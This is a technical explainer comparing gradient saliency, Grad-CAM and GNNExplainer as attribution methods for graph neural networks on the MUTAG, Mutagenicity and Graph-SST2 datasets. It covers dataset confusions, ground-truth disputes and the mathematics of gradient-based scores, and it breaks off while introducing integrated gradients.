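# Comparing GNNExplainer, gradient saliency and Grad-CAM as explanations of graph neural network predictions on MUTAG and Graph-SST2

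## Graph neural networks and what it means to explain one prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and predicts properties of the whole graph or its parts. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) lists drug design, recommender systems and fraud detection among the uses. A trained GNN can label a molecule mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations) or a sentence positive. It outputs a label with a probability, but doesn't show which atoms, bonds or words mattered.

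Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer each score the parts of one input graph by their importance to one prediction. They compute different quantities, and the differences are hard to follow without knowing how a GNN computes a label from a graph.

### A molecule and a sentence as graphs

Besides nodes and edges, most GNNs need a vector of numbers for each node, known as the node's features. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms with a nitro group attached (one nitrogen bonded to two oxygens). Without the hydrogens, its graph has nine nodes, one per atom, and nine edges, one per bond. A simple choice of features is a vector with a single 1 in the position for the atom's element and 0s elsewhere: (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen.

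Sentences take more preparation than molecules to turn into graphs. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) made each word a node and used a parser, a program that finds grammatical dependencies, to supply the edges. For "the film is not good", a parser would typically link "the" to "film", and "film", "is" and "not" to "good". The node features came from BERT, a language model that turns each word into a vector of 768 numbers. Scores on individual features are much less useful for sentences than for molecules, because people can't interpret a single number in a word vector the way a chemist can interpret a feature that marks an atom as nitrogen.

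### From node vectors to a probability

Most GNNs work by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme, in which every node repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors:

$$a_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} \mathrm{message}(h_v, h_w, b_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\mathrm{new}} = \mathrm{update}(h_v, a_v)$$

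$h_v$ is the vector of node $v$ before the round (at the start, its features), and $h_v^{\mathrm{new}}$ is its vector afterwards. $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $b_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and its neighbour $w$, such as the bond type. The message function computes a message from each neighbour, $a_v$ is the sum of these messages, and the update function combines $a_v$ with $h_v$. Training sets the parameters of the two functions, and the functions may differ from round to round.

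The nitrogen in nitrobenzene has one carbon neighbour and two oxygen neighbours. If each message is the neighbour's vector, the messages add up to (1, 0, 2), and after the update the nitrogen's vector can reflect its surroundings as well as its element. Each such round is one layer of the network. A second layer lets information travel two edges, so the carbon next to the nitro group receives information from both oxygens. In general, *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) explains that $k$ layers give each node information from up to $k$ edges away. This makes a prediction harder to explain, because by the last layer the carbon's vector describes a whole neighbourhood, and a high score for the carbon may be due to the oxygens.

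Three GNN designs are common in comparisons of explainers, and they differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN), introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* by Kipf and Welling (2016), updates a node $v$ by adding up the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours, with each node $w$'s vector divided by $\sqrt{d_v d_w}$, where $d$ is a node's number of edges plus one for a connection to itself. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), from Xu and colleagues, takes a plain sum, with an adjustable weight on the node's own vector, and passes the result through a small neural network. The graph attention network (GAT), from *Graph Attention Networks* by Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), learns how much weight to give each neighbour, with the weights around any node adding up to 1.

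Before any learned transformation, GIN's sum for the nitrogen atom can be (1, 1, 2), while GCN's is about (0.25, 0.25, 0.71). Xu and colleagues proved that averaging loses information that a sum keeps. For example, an atom whose only neighbour is one oxygen and an atom whose only neighbours are two oxygens both get the average (0, 0, 1), so a network that averages cannot count the oxygens at that step. More powerful designs exist, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

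To classify a whole graph, the network must combine its node vectors into one vector. This step, called the readout, usually takes the sum, average or maximum over all nodes. The result must not depend on the order of the nodes, because the numbering of atoms in a file is arbitrary. Many models read out only the last layer, but the original GIN also reads out every earlier layer and joins the results. An explanation computed from GIN's last layer alone would therefore miss the earlier layers' direct contribution to the prediction.

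A final classifier converts the graph vector into one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With two classes, these probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 3 and −1 give the first class a probability of about 0.98, and so do logits of 10 and 6.

### Explaining a trained model after the fact

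A post-hoc explainer takes a network with fixed weights and explains its prediction for one input graph. Kakkad and colleagues contrast this with self-interpretable models, whose designers build the explanation into the network and train both together, often with some loss of accuracy. Other explainers describe a model's general behaviour, for example by generating graphs that it classifies with high confidence, and counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change to a graph that would alter its label. Gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer only assign importance scores within a single graph, a task for which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word "attribution".

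Gradient saliency makes one backward pass (the same derivative calculation that training uses) from the class score to the input, and measures how strongly the score responds to small changes to the input. Grad-CAM also makes one backward pass but stops at a hidden layer, usually the last, and combines the gradients with that layer's node vectors. GNNExplainer runs a small optimisation for each graph, adjusting weights on the edges and features until it finds a reduced graph that preserves the prediction.

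### Scores, masks and the top k

The scores can apply to nodes, edges or features. A node mask has one score per node, and an edge mask has one per edge. For features, *torch_geometric.explain*, the explanation module of the GNN library PyTorch Geometric, allows one score per feature for the whole graph or a separate score for every feature of every node, according to its documentation.

The three methods return different kinds of mask. In the classification by Yuan and colleagues, gradient saliency can score nodes, edges or features, Grad-CAM scores only nodes, and GNNExplainer scores edges and features. Comparing all three therefore requires converting some of the masks. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) turns edge masks into node masks by giving each node the average score of its edges. This is reasonable, but it can change how atoms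 rank. If an edge mask for nitrobenzene gives 0.9 to both nitrogen–oxygen bonds and 0.3 to the carbon–nitrogen bond, each oxygen gets 0.9 and the nitrogen gets 0.7. The nitrogen, at the centre of the nitro group, ranks below both oxygens only because it has a third, lower-scoring bond.

Gilmer and colleagues treated each chemical bond as two directed edges, one in each direction. An edge mask can then hold two different scores for one bond, and the user has to decide whether to average them, add them or take the larger.

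A soft mask has continuous scores, conventionally between 0 and 1. A hard mask has only zeros and ones, so it picks out a definite part of the graph, and flipping its values selects everything outside the explanation. Soft masks are easier to optimise because a computer can adjust continuous scores in small steps, but they have two known drawbacks. *Zorro* (2021), which proposes a hard-mask alternative, points out that people find soft masks harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues also describe an "introduced evidence" problem. An edge with a weight of 0.4, for example, is neither present nor absent, and feeding it to the network may add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain.

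One way to turn soft scores into a hard mask is to keep every element that scores at or above a threshold, such as 0.5. Raw gradients have no natural range, so they need rescaling first, and the rescaling affects how many elements are kept. Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring elements avoids this because it uses only the order of the scores. PyTorch Geometric offers both methods, plus a mixed option that keeps the top $k$ elements at their soft values and sets the rest to zero. The mixed option is easy to confuse with a hard mask, but the model can make different predictions on the two masked graphs.

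The choice of $k$ is still a matter of judgement. Three nodes are more than half of "the film is not good" but only a tenth of a thirty-atom molecule, which is one reason to keep a fixed percentage of each graph, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark built on power grids, states that there is no "good" size for an explanation. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, reports results for five values of $k$ between 5 and 25, which is more informative than using a single cut-off.

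### Which output to explain

An importance score measures how much part of the input matters to a particular number that the network produces, and the user has to choose that number. The first step is to choose a class, either the predicted one or the true one. These are the same if the network classifies the molecule correctly. If it wrongly classifies a harmless molecule as mutagenic, scores for the predicted class show what pushed the network towards the mistake, while scores for the true class show what evidence for "harmless" was outweighed. Someone debugging the model probably wants both.

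PyTorch Geometric has a setting for this, but its option names can mislead. With "model", the explainer uses the model's own output as the target. With "phenomenon", the user supplies the target, normally the true label, and the documentation describes the result as an explanation of the phenomenon that the model is trying to predict. The explainer runs the same trained network in both cases, so switching to the true label changes which class the scores refer to without adding any information about chemistry that the network lacks.

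The user must also choose between the logit and the probability. For two classes, with $z_o$ as the logit of the other class, the gradients have a simple relationship:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c(1-p_c)\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_o}{\partial x}\right)$$

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is about 0.02 when the network is 98% confident, so probability gradients become tiny for confident predictions. This doesn't change the ranking within one graph, because every score shrinks by the same factor, but it makes raw scores hard to compare between a confident and an unconfident prediction. The subtraction in the brackets, however, can change the ranking even within a graph. An atom that raises both logits equally has a large gradient for $z_c$ and none for $p_c$. Whether such an atom is important is debatable, because it contributes to the score of the class without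 helping to decide between the classes.

### What the model used and what causes the label

The parts of the input a model used to predict that a molecule is mutagenic may differ from the parts that cause mutations. Suppose an explainer highlights a bromine atom in a mutagenic molecule instead of the nitro group that a chemist would consider responsible. The explainer may have failed, or the network might have learned to rely on bromine because it was common among the mutagenic molecules in the training data. In the second case, the explanation correctly identifies what the model used, even if bromine does not cause mutations.

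In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a demonstration outside the graph setting. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. They then computed two versions of Shapley values, a standard way of dividing credit for a prediction among features. The version that breaks the correlations between features gave body mass index no credit, which is right as a description of the model, while the version that respects those correlations gave it credit although the model never received it.

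Each version suits a different purpose. In an experiment with loan data, Chen and colleagues let hypothetical applicants change the features that each version ranked highest. Changing the features chosen by the version true to the model lowered the predicted risk of default far more. That version suits applicants because they have to deal with the bank's actual model. In a second experiment, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The version true to the data recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had ignored. This is more useful to a biologist, who cares about the genes rather than any particular model.

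Yuan and colleagues write that GNN explanations should identify what is important to the model rather than to humans, a view shared by much of the literature. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), for example, argue in *Measuring What Matters* that a network may have internalised patterns that diverge from the labels people assign. This view seems right for gradient saliency, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, which all compute their scores from the trained network. Kakkad and colleagues raise a common complaint, that post-hoc methods may be inaccurate because they can pick out features with only a spurious correlation to the task. On this view, if the network depends on such a feature, the explainer should pick it out, and the fault is in the network.

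Drawing conclusions about the world from an explanation of the model requires further assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classes all gradient-based scores as associational, and holds that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. This may be slightly too strict for claims about the network itself, since a gradient does measure how the network's output responds to a tiny change in its input. But it doesn't show how bacteria would respond if a chemist removed the nitro group. High accuracy doesn't remove the need for further assumptions, because two substructures that usually occur together can predict the label about equally well, and the network may have learned to rely on either one.

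## MUTAG and Graph-SST2, and the classifiers trained on them

In the literature on GNN explanation, MUTAG refers to two different sets of molecules. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the method, describes MUTAG as 4,337 molecules. In *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020), a collection of over 120 graph datasets, MUTAG has only 188 molecules, and the set of 4,337 is called Mutagenicity. The difference matters because the explanation usually treated as correct, a nitro or amino group, is a reasonable guess for the larger set but close to useless for the smaller one.

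### Two sets of molecules

MUTAG, the smaller dataset, comes from a 1991 paper by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. They collected published test results for over 200 compounds, all with at least one nitro group and an aromatic ring, and fitted a formula for the potency of 188 of them. The results came from the Ames test, in which researchers expose *Salmonella* bacteria that can't make an essential amino acid to a chemical, and count the colonies that regain the ability through mutation. According to *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, 125 of the 188 compounds have high mutagenic activity and 63 have little or none. A classifier that always predicts "mutagenic" is therefore right 66% of the time.

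The Mutagenicity dataset has a different origin from MUTAG. *NICE* (2026), an explainer paper, credits it to Kazius, McGuire and Bursi (2005). The dataset covers many kinds of compound besides nitro compounds, and its classes are more even than MUTAG's, with 2,401 mutagens and 1,936 non-mutagens.

| | MUTAG | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 188 | 4,337 |
| Average atoms | 17.9 | 30.3 |
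| Average bonds | 19.8 | 30.8 |
| Average edges, counting each bond twice | 39.6 | 61.5 |
| Hydrogen atoms | removed | included |
| Origin | Debnath and colleagues, 1991 | Kazius and colleagues, 2005 |

Published averages for the 188 molecules don't always match the table. *Literature Review* gives 26 atoms and 27.9 bonds, while PyTorch Geometric's *torch geometric.datasets.TUDataset* gives about 17.9 nodes and 39.6 edges. These figures are consistent, because the second set excludes hydrogens and counts every bond in both directions. The *README for dataset MUTAG* explains that the dataset's compilers removed the hydrogens. Each hydrogen has exactly one bond, so removing about 8.1 of them per molecule lowers both averages by 8.1, leaving about 19.8 bonds, or 39.6 edges when each is counted twice.

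The quickest way to tell whether a paper used MUTAG or Mutagenicity is to check the number of molecules. If the paper omits it, the average graph size also distinguishes them, as does a figure showing hydrogen atoms, which only Mutagenicity includes. Ying and colleagues, for example, list hydrogen among the atom features that their method found important. The citation is unreliable, because Ying and colleagues cite Debnath's 1991 paper for the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, also credits Debnath, beside a figure from a paper that used Mutagenicity.

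Some papers were still mixing up the two datasets' names in 2024. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) calls the 4,337 molecules MUTAG, and *MAGE* (2024) uses "Mutagenicity" in its text and "Mutag" in its table. Other explainer papers did use the 188 compounds, including *RelEx* (2020), which tested saliency maps and GNNExplainer on them. The "mutagenicity dataset" in *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) is a third set, with roughly 6,500 molecules.

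### The atoms that are supposed to matter

A ground-truth explanation is the part of a graph that people believe determines the label. For mutagenic molecules, the usual candidates are nitro groups (NO₂), amino groups (NH₂) and carbon rings, and the first two have a sound chemical basis. Enzymes can reduce a nitro group on an aromatic ring or oxidise an amino group, and either reaction can lead to a nitrenium ion, whose positively charged nitrogen reacts with DNA. Kim, Matuszek and colleagues calculated the charge on that nitrogen for ions from 50 mutagenic compounds with such groups and from 201 known drugs in *Theoretical Investigations into the Role of Aryl Nitrenium Ions’ Stability* (2011).

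Bacterial experiments support the enzyme route. *Structural activity relationship between Salmonella-mutagenicity and nitro-orientation* (2003) reports that two compounds with paired nitro groups were far more mutagenic in bacteria that overproduce two of the enzymes. The same study found that potency depends on where the nitro groups sit on the rings. Two molecules with identical groups can therefore differ greatly in potency, and a ground truth that marks only the groups does not capture this difference.

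Datasets can also label Ames test results differently. The 1991 data came from a single bacterial strain, TA98. TU Berlin's *Data Set Characteristics Version 1* gives a broader rule for a later benchmark that includes Kazius's data. A compound is positive if it significantly increases colony growth in at least one strain, with or without S9 mix, a liver extract that supplies enzymes bacteria lack. A compound that becomes mutagenic only after the liver has processed it could be negative in one test and positive in another.

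Researchers disagree on which parts of a molecule belong in the ground truth. Ying and colleagues counted the carbon ring, NH₂ and NO₂, and Yuan and colleagues mention carbon rings and NO₂. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced the rival method PGExplainer, drops the rings because they occur in both classes, leaving NH₂ and NO₂. It scores explanations only on mutagenic molecules because it has no expected answer for the others. *MotifExplainer* (2022) acknowledges that MUTAG has no ground truth for explanations but uses the same two groups. *NICE* (2026) also uses them.

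The disagreement over whether carbon rings belong in a correct explanation affects which explainer is judged better. The PGExplainer paper criticises GNNExplainer for highlighting carbon rings and only part of a nitro group in one molecule. *PAGE* (2024), which introduced another explainer, treats highlighting the complete carbon ring and the nitro group as a success that its competitors failed to match.

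Dropping the rings because they occur in both classes may be a mistake, since their number or position can still matter. Debnath and colleagues found that compounds with three or more fused rings (rings that share a side) are much more potent than those with one or two. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph benchmarks, takes this as a sign that structure could be informative as well as atom type. A network could learn to use fused rings, and an explainer that correctly reported this would score lower under the NH₂ and NO₂ standard.

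If the argument is sound, however, it also rules out nitro groups as the ground truth for the 188-molecule MUTAG. Every compound in it is a nitro compound, so the presence of a nitro group cannot separate the 125 mutagenic compounds from the 63 non-mutagenic ones. Amino groups aren't much better, because the graphs omit hydrogens. An amino group is then a nitrogen with one neighbour, and there are no nitrogen–hydrogen bonds for an edge mask to highlight.

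A network can still use the number of nitro groups. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested this on a GNN trained on MUTAG, using 6,000 artificial graphs, 1,000 for each number of nitro groups from zero to five. The predicted probability of "mutagenic" rose steadily with the number of groups, and "non-mutagenic" was the more probable class when there were too few. This is good evidence about one network's behaviour, though artificial graphs may differ from real molecules in ways that affect the output. The result also makes masks harder to interpret. If the network classifies a molecule as mutagenic with two nitro groups but not with one, each group matters only because the other is there, and a score per atom can't show that.

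On Mutagenicity, where many molecules have no nitro group, the ground truth makes more sense but is incomplete. *PAGE* shows a mutagenic molecule with none of the expected groups. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* notes that chemists have linked dozens of structures to mutagenicity, of which the nitro group is the most cited. The paper's method picked out trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups as evidence for the non-mutagenic class, which fits with Kazius and colleagues' description of them as detoxifying. It also found haloalkenes (carbon–carbon double bonds with a halogen attached) as a concept for both classes. An explainer could therefore be right about a network but wrong by the NH₂ and NO₂ standard, for example if it marks a haloalkene or a detoxifying group that the network relies on.

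### One sentence on its way into Graph-SST2

Yuan and colleagues built graph datasets from text because anyone can read a sentence and judge whether "good" or "the" should matter to its classification. One of these datasets, Graph-SST2, comes from SST-2, a set of film-review excerpts labelled positive or negative.

A Biaffine parser scores how likely each word is to depend on each other word, then builds a tree from the best-scoring links. Here the tree has four directed edges, three of which join "good" to "film", "is" and "not". Because a tree has no rings, removing "good" breaks this graph into three pieces, whereas removing one atom from a benzene ring leaves the other five connected.

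The parser also labels each edge with a grammatical role, such as subject or negation. Yuan and colleagues discard these labels because most GNNs can't use them. The edge between "not" and "good" is then represented the same way as the edge between "is" and "good", so the network can distinguish a negation only through the word vectors. The edges keep their directions, which affect message passing. If edges ran only from "good" to its dependents, messages would pass from "good" to "not" but not from "not" to "good".

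Finally, a pre-trained twelve-layer BERT model supplies the word vectors, giving the finished graph 3,840 feature values. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune BERT on the sentiment labels because doing so could encode the label in the word vectors and leave little for the GNN to do.

Graph-SST2 has 67,349 training graphs, 872 validation graphs and 1,821 test graphs, with an average of 10.2 nodes per graph. This average understates the length of test sentences, because SST-2's training set contains many short phrases cut from longer sentences, while its validation and test sets contain full sentences. Graph-SST5, which Yuan and colleagues built from whole sentences in the same source, averages 19.8 nodes. Keeping 30% of the words therefore means keeping about three words in an average Graph-SST2 graph, but probably about six in a test sentence.

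Yuan and colleagues trained two-layer GNNs on these graphs and reported accuracies of 0.892 for a GCN, 0.901 for a GAT and 0.873 for a GIN. On 1,821 test sentences, the standard error of an accuracy near 0.9 is about 0.7 percentage points, so the gap between the GCN and the GAT could easily be due to chance.

### What a word's vector already contains

BERT's vectors are contextual, meaning that a word's vector depends on the words around it. Older methods give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT passes the whole sentence through twelve layers that each mix information between words, so "good" gets different vectors in "the film is not good" and "a good film". In the first example, the vector for "good" can carry the negation before the GNN passes any messages.

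BERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so an explainer's score for a word applies to a mixture of the word and its context. This weakens any claim that one word mattered. Suppose an explainer gives "good" the highest score in "the film is not good" and "not" a low score. The network may still have used the negation, because the vector for "good" also depends on "not". Even "the" could get a high score for the same reason.

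Deleting a word has a similar problem. If a researcher removes the node for "not" but leaves the other four vectors unchanged, all four still contain information about "not". The prediction may hardly change even if the negation was decisive, so the test can understate a word's importance. Using BERT without fine-tuning doesn't help, because the pre-trained model already mixes context into every vector.

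There are two ways around this. One is to delete the word from the text and rerun BERT and the parser. This removes the word properly, but it tests the whole pipeline rather than the GNN, and the parser may analyse the remaining words differently. The other is to train a GNN on fixed word vectors, so information about neighbouring words can only arrive through the edges. That makes explanations much easier to interpret, but probably makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

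### Whether the edges help

The parse may add little if the word vectors already contain their context. Training the same network without the edges, so that it transforms each word vector separately and then averages them, would test this. Yuan and colleagues don't report this control for Graph-SST2, but they do report an accuracy of 0.912 for BERT itself, fine-tuned on the sentences without their parses. So the edges aren't necessary for this level of accuracy, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because fine-tuning gave BERT an advantage over the GNNs.

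He and Mishne (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*. They trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers while studying how closely GNNExplainer follows the signs of edge gradients. They measured the networks' performance by AUROC, the percentage of positive–negative pairs in which the network gives the positive graph the higher score. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100.

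| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 69.23 | 63.46 | 73.08 | 73.08 | 73.08 |
| MUTAG, GAT | 73.08 | 65.38 | 65.38 | 65.38 | 61.54 |
| MUTAG, GIN | 84.62 | 76.92 | 88.46 | 76.92 | 73.08 |
| Graph-SST2, GCN | 80.76 | 83.64 | 87.38 | 88.19 | 85.29 |
| Graph-SST2, GAT | 83.35 | 81.89 | 84.84 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Graph-SST2, GIN | 82.13 | 87.64 | 87.43 | 88.30 | 88.19 |

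On Graph-SST2, the GCN improved from 80.76 with one layer to 88.19 with four, and the GIN gained over five points from its second layer. These gains would be expected if information from neighbouring words helps. But each extra layer also adds parameters and another non-linear step, which might help even without edges. Until someone trains the same models without edges for comparison, a high score for an edge in Graph-SST2 is weak evidence that grammar mattered to the prediction.

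### Checking the classifier before explaining it

The GATs with four and five layers scored exactly 50.00 on Graph-SST2. A network gets this score if it gives every sentence the same output, so training had probably collapsed. Nothing in the sentence affects such an output, so there is nothing to explain, but an explainer will still return an explanation. Gradients may be tiny or pure rounding error, but rescaling them to between 0 and 1 makes them look like any other scores, and keeping the top three words selects three even if none affected the output.

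An explanation can look plausible even when the classifier is poor. Chaszczewicz recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier on random labels, so it could do no better than guessing. For a picture of a handwritten zero, many saliency methods produced maps that looked much like those for a properly trained network.

A weak classifier that hasn't collapsed causes a subtler problem, which Chaszczewicz lists among the known pitfalls of testing GNN explainers. A MUTAG network with an AUROC of 61.54 may not have learned to use the atoms that a chemist expects, so an explainer that misses them isn't necessarily wrong. An explainer that marks nitro groups for such a network may be matching the chemist's expectations without showing what the model uses.

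Poor networks are less of a problem for He and Mishne's main question, because two explainers can agree or disagree about them as well as about good ones. Anyone who wants to learn what makes a molecule mutagenic should use only the explanations of the better networks.

Even the better MUTAG scores are uncertain, because the test set must have been tiny. All fifteen are multiples of 1/52. Thirteen mutagens and four non-mutagens would produce exactly this pattern, since they form 52 pairs, and other small combinations are possible. A tenth of MUTAG is about 19 molecules, which is in the same range. (The pattern also confirms that He and Mishne used the 188-molecule set, as a tenth of Mutagenicity would give far finer steps.)

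Each of the 52 pairs is worth almost two points of AUROC. If the network moved a single non-mutagen from below all thirteen mutagens to above them, the AUROC would fall by 25 points, nearly the whole difference between the best and worst networks in the table. The GINs' lead on MUTAG may be real, but the plain sum may not be the cause, since He and Mishne used a version of GIN that also takes in edge features such as bond types.

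Morris and colleagues recommend a more reliable procedure for small datasets. It divides the data into ten parts, tests on each part after training on the rest, and repeats this ten times with new divisions. For MUTAG, each test part still has only 18 or 19 molecules, but every molecule gets tested and the variation between runs can be measured. On ENZYMES, a set of 600 proteins, they found standard deviations of about 7 percentage points across the hundred individual runs for most methods, compared with 1 or 2 points across the ten repetitions. MUTAG has less than a third as many graphs, so a five-point difference between two classifiers on a single split is little reason to prefer one of them.

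## Computing gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

Gradient saliency starts from the derivative of a class score with respect to the input. For a node $v$ with features $x_v$, the gradient of the logit $z_c$ is

$$g_v = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_v}$$

This vector has one entry per feature. An entry of 2 means that raising the feature by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02.

### From a gradient to one score per node

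To rank atoms or words, the user has to reduce each gradient vector to a single number, and there is no agreed way to do it. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, took the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared entries. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, set the negative entries to zero and took the norm of what remained. Longa and colleagues suggest the largest magnitude among the entries. These choices can rank the same two atoms differently:

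| | Atom A, gradient (3, 0, 0) | Atom B, gradient (2, −2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3 | 3.46 |
| Squared norm | 9 | 12 |
| Largest magnitude | 3 | 2 |
| Norm without negative entries | 3 | 2.83 |

The norm measures the size of the response but not its sign, so an atom that pushes the network towards "mutagenic" can score the same as one that pushes against it. Squaring the norm keeps the order of the nodes but increases the ratios between their scores. If the top node has a score of 1, a node with 60% of its norm scores 0.6 before squaring and 0.36 after, so it no longer passes a threshold of 0.5. Taking the largest magnitude ignores every feature except one. That may be acceptable for a handful of atom features, but a word's score would then depend on only one of BERT's 768 numbers.

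Pope and colleagues discard negative gradient entries to keep only the parts of the input that contribute positively to the class. But a gradient entry describes the effect of increasing a feature, not the effect of its present value. If a feature in a word vector is −0.8 and its gradient is −2, then to a first approximation the feature adds 1.6 to the logit compared with a value of zero, yet the rule discards it.

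Baldassarre and Azizpour give an example in which the gradient's sign matters. They trained a GNN on an artificial infection task in which each node is a person, and a sick person infects every neighbour who isn't immune, unless the link between them is virtual. For an immune person who stayed healthy, the signed gradient had a negative entry for "immune", which is the right explanation. Guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that sets negative gradients to zero throughout the backward pass, highlighted a sick neighbour instead.

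The infection task also shows the difference between sensitivity and contribution. One initially healthy person caught the disease from a neighbour, but saliency gave a high score to the person's own initial health because the output would have been even higher if they had been sick from the start. This score correctly describes how the network responds to changes, but it is a poor explanation of why the person became infected.

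### Atom types that are absent

One-hot atom features increase the difference between sensitivity and contribution. Suppose a nitrogen atom has features (0, 1, 0), in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, and gradient (−0.5, 0.2, 2.0). The gradient's norm is about 2.07, and nearly all of it comes from the oxygen entry. The atom therefore gets a high score mainly because a small increase in its oxygen feature would change the network's output a lot, even though its nitrogen feature contributes only 0.2.

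The Mutagenicity dataset distinguishes 14 elements, so 13 of the 14 entries in each atom's gradient are for elements other than the atom's own. A small step along any of these 13 leads to an input that corresponds to no atom and did not occur in the network's training data. With three elements, such an input would be (0, 1, 0.01).

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by the feature's value and adds up the products:

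$$s_v = \sum_j x_{v,j}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{v,j}}$$

For a one-hot vector, gradient times input picks out the gradient entry for the element that is present, with its sign, so the nitrogen above gets 0.2. A feature with value 0 always gets a score of 0, so the absence of something can never count as evidence. Baldassarre and Azizpour coded binary features as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 to help a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the inputs layer by layer. The same coding would let gradient times input give a nonzero score to an absent feature.

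The network's behaviour on real molecules doesn't fully determine even the entry for the element that is present. One-hot entries always add up to 1, so if the network begins by applying a linear layer with a bias to each atom separately, adding the same vector to the weights of every element and subtracting it from the bias would leave every real molecule's prediction unchanged. But it would shift all the gradient entries for an atom by the same amount. The differences between entries would not change, and they have a clearer meaning. For example, 2.0 minus 0.2 estimates the effect of replacing the nitrogen with an oxygen.

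### Scoring edges

Gradients can only be taken with respect to numbers, and many graphs have no numbers on their edges. Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that no gradient reaches the connections in such graphs, although the presence of a connection is itself information. They suggest collecting gradients at the intermediate steps of message passing.

A simpler solution, now common, is to give every edge a weight of 1, multiply the edge's message by it, and differentiate with respect to the weight. If the edge from $u$ to $v$ has weight $e_{uv}$ and carries the message $m_{uv}^{(l)}$ in layer $l$, and each node adds up its messages, the chain rule gives

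$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial e_{uv}} = \sum_l \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_v^{(l)}} \cdot m_{uv}^{(l)}$$

where $a_v^{(l)}$ is the sum of the messages that $v$ receives in that layer. Each term multiplies what the edge carries by how much the logit responds to it. An edge derivative is therefore already a kind of gradient times input.

Edge saliency has a clearer meaning than node saliency because deleting an edge means moving its weight from 1 to 0. The derivative at 1 is therefore a straight-line estimate of how far the logit would fall. A derivative of 0.5 predicts a fall of 0.5, and one of −0.5 predicts a rise of the same size. Many programs take the absolute value, which hides whether the logit would fall or rise.

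PyTorch Geometric (PyG) follows this scheme. According to its *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.captum*, it creates a mask of ones, with one entry per directed edge, and enables gradients for it. PyG applies the same mask to every message-passing layer, which is why the formula sums over layers.

In a GCN, the derivative with respect to an edge's weight depends on where the weight is applied. A GCN divides each message by a factor that depends on the degrees of the two nodes. If the user passes the weights to the GCN layer as ordinary edge weights, lowering one weight also changes these degrees, and therefore the strength of neighbouring messages. PyG's explanation mask multiplies the messages after this division, so it doesn't change the degrees. Only the derivative through the edge weights estimates the effect of deleting the edge and running the GCN again.

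### Saturation

Gradients measure how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so they can be zero even for features that matter to the prediction. Suppose a network's score for "mutagenic" is $\min(1, n_1 + n_2)$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are 1 if the first and second nitro groups are present and 0 otherwise. With both present, the sum is 2 and the score is capped at 1. Slightly reducing either $n_1$ or $n_2$ doesn't change the score, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input, even though removing both groups would lower the score from 1 to 0.

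Yuan and colleagues list saturation among the main weaknesses of saliency. Taking the gradient of the logit rather than the probability removes the flattening that softmax causes, but the hidden layers can still saturate, as in this example.

Integrated gradients addresses the problem by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline, an input meant to be neutral, to the real input:

$$s_{v,j} = (x_{v,j} - x'_{j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{v,j}}\bigg|_{x' + \alpha(x - x')} d\alpha$$

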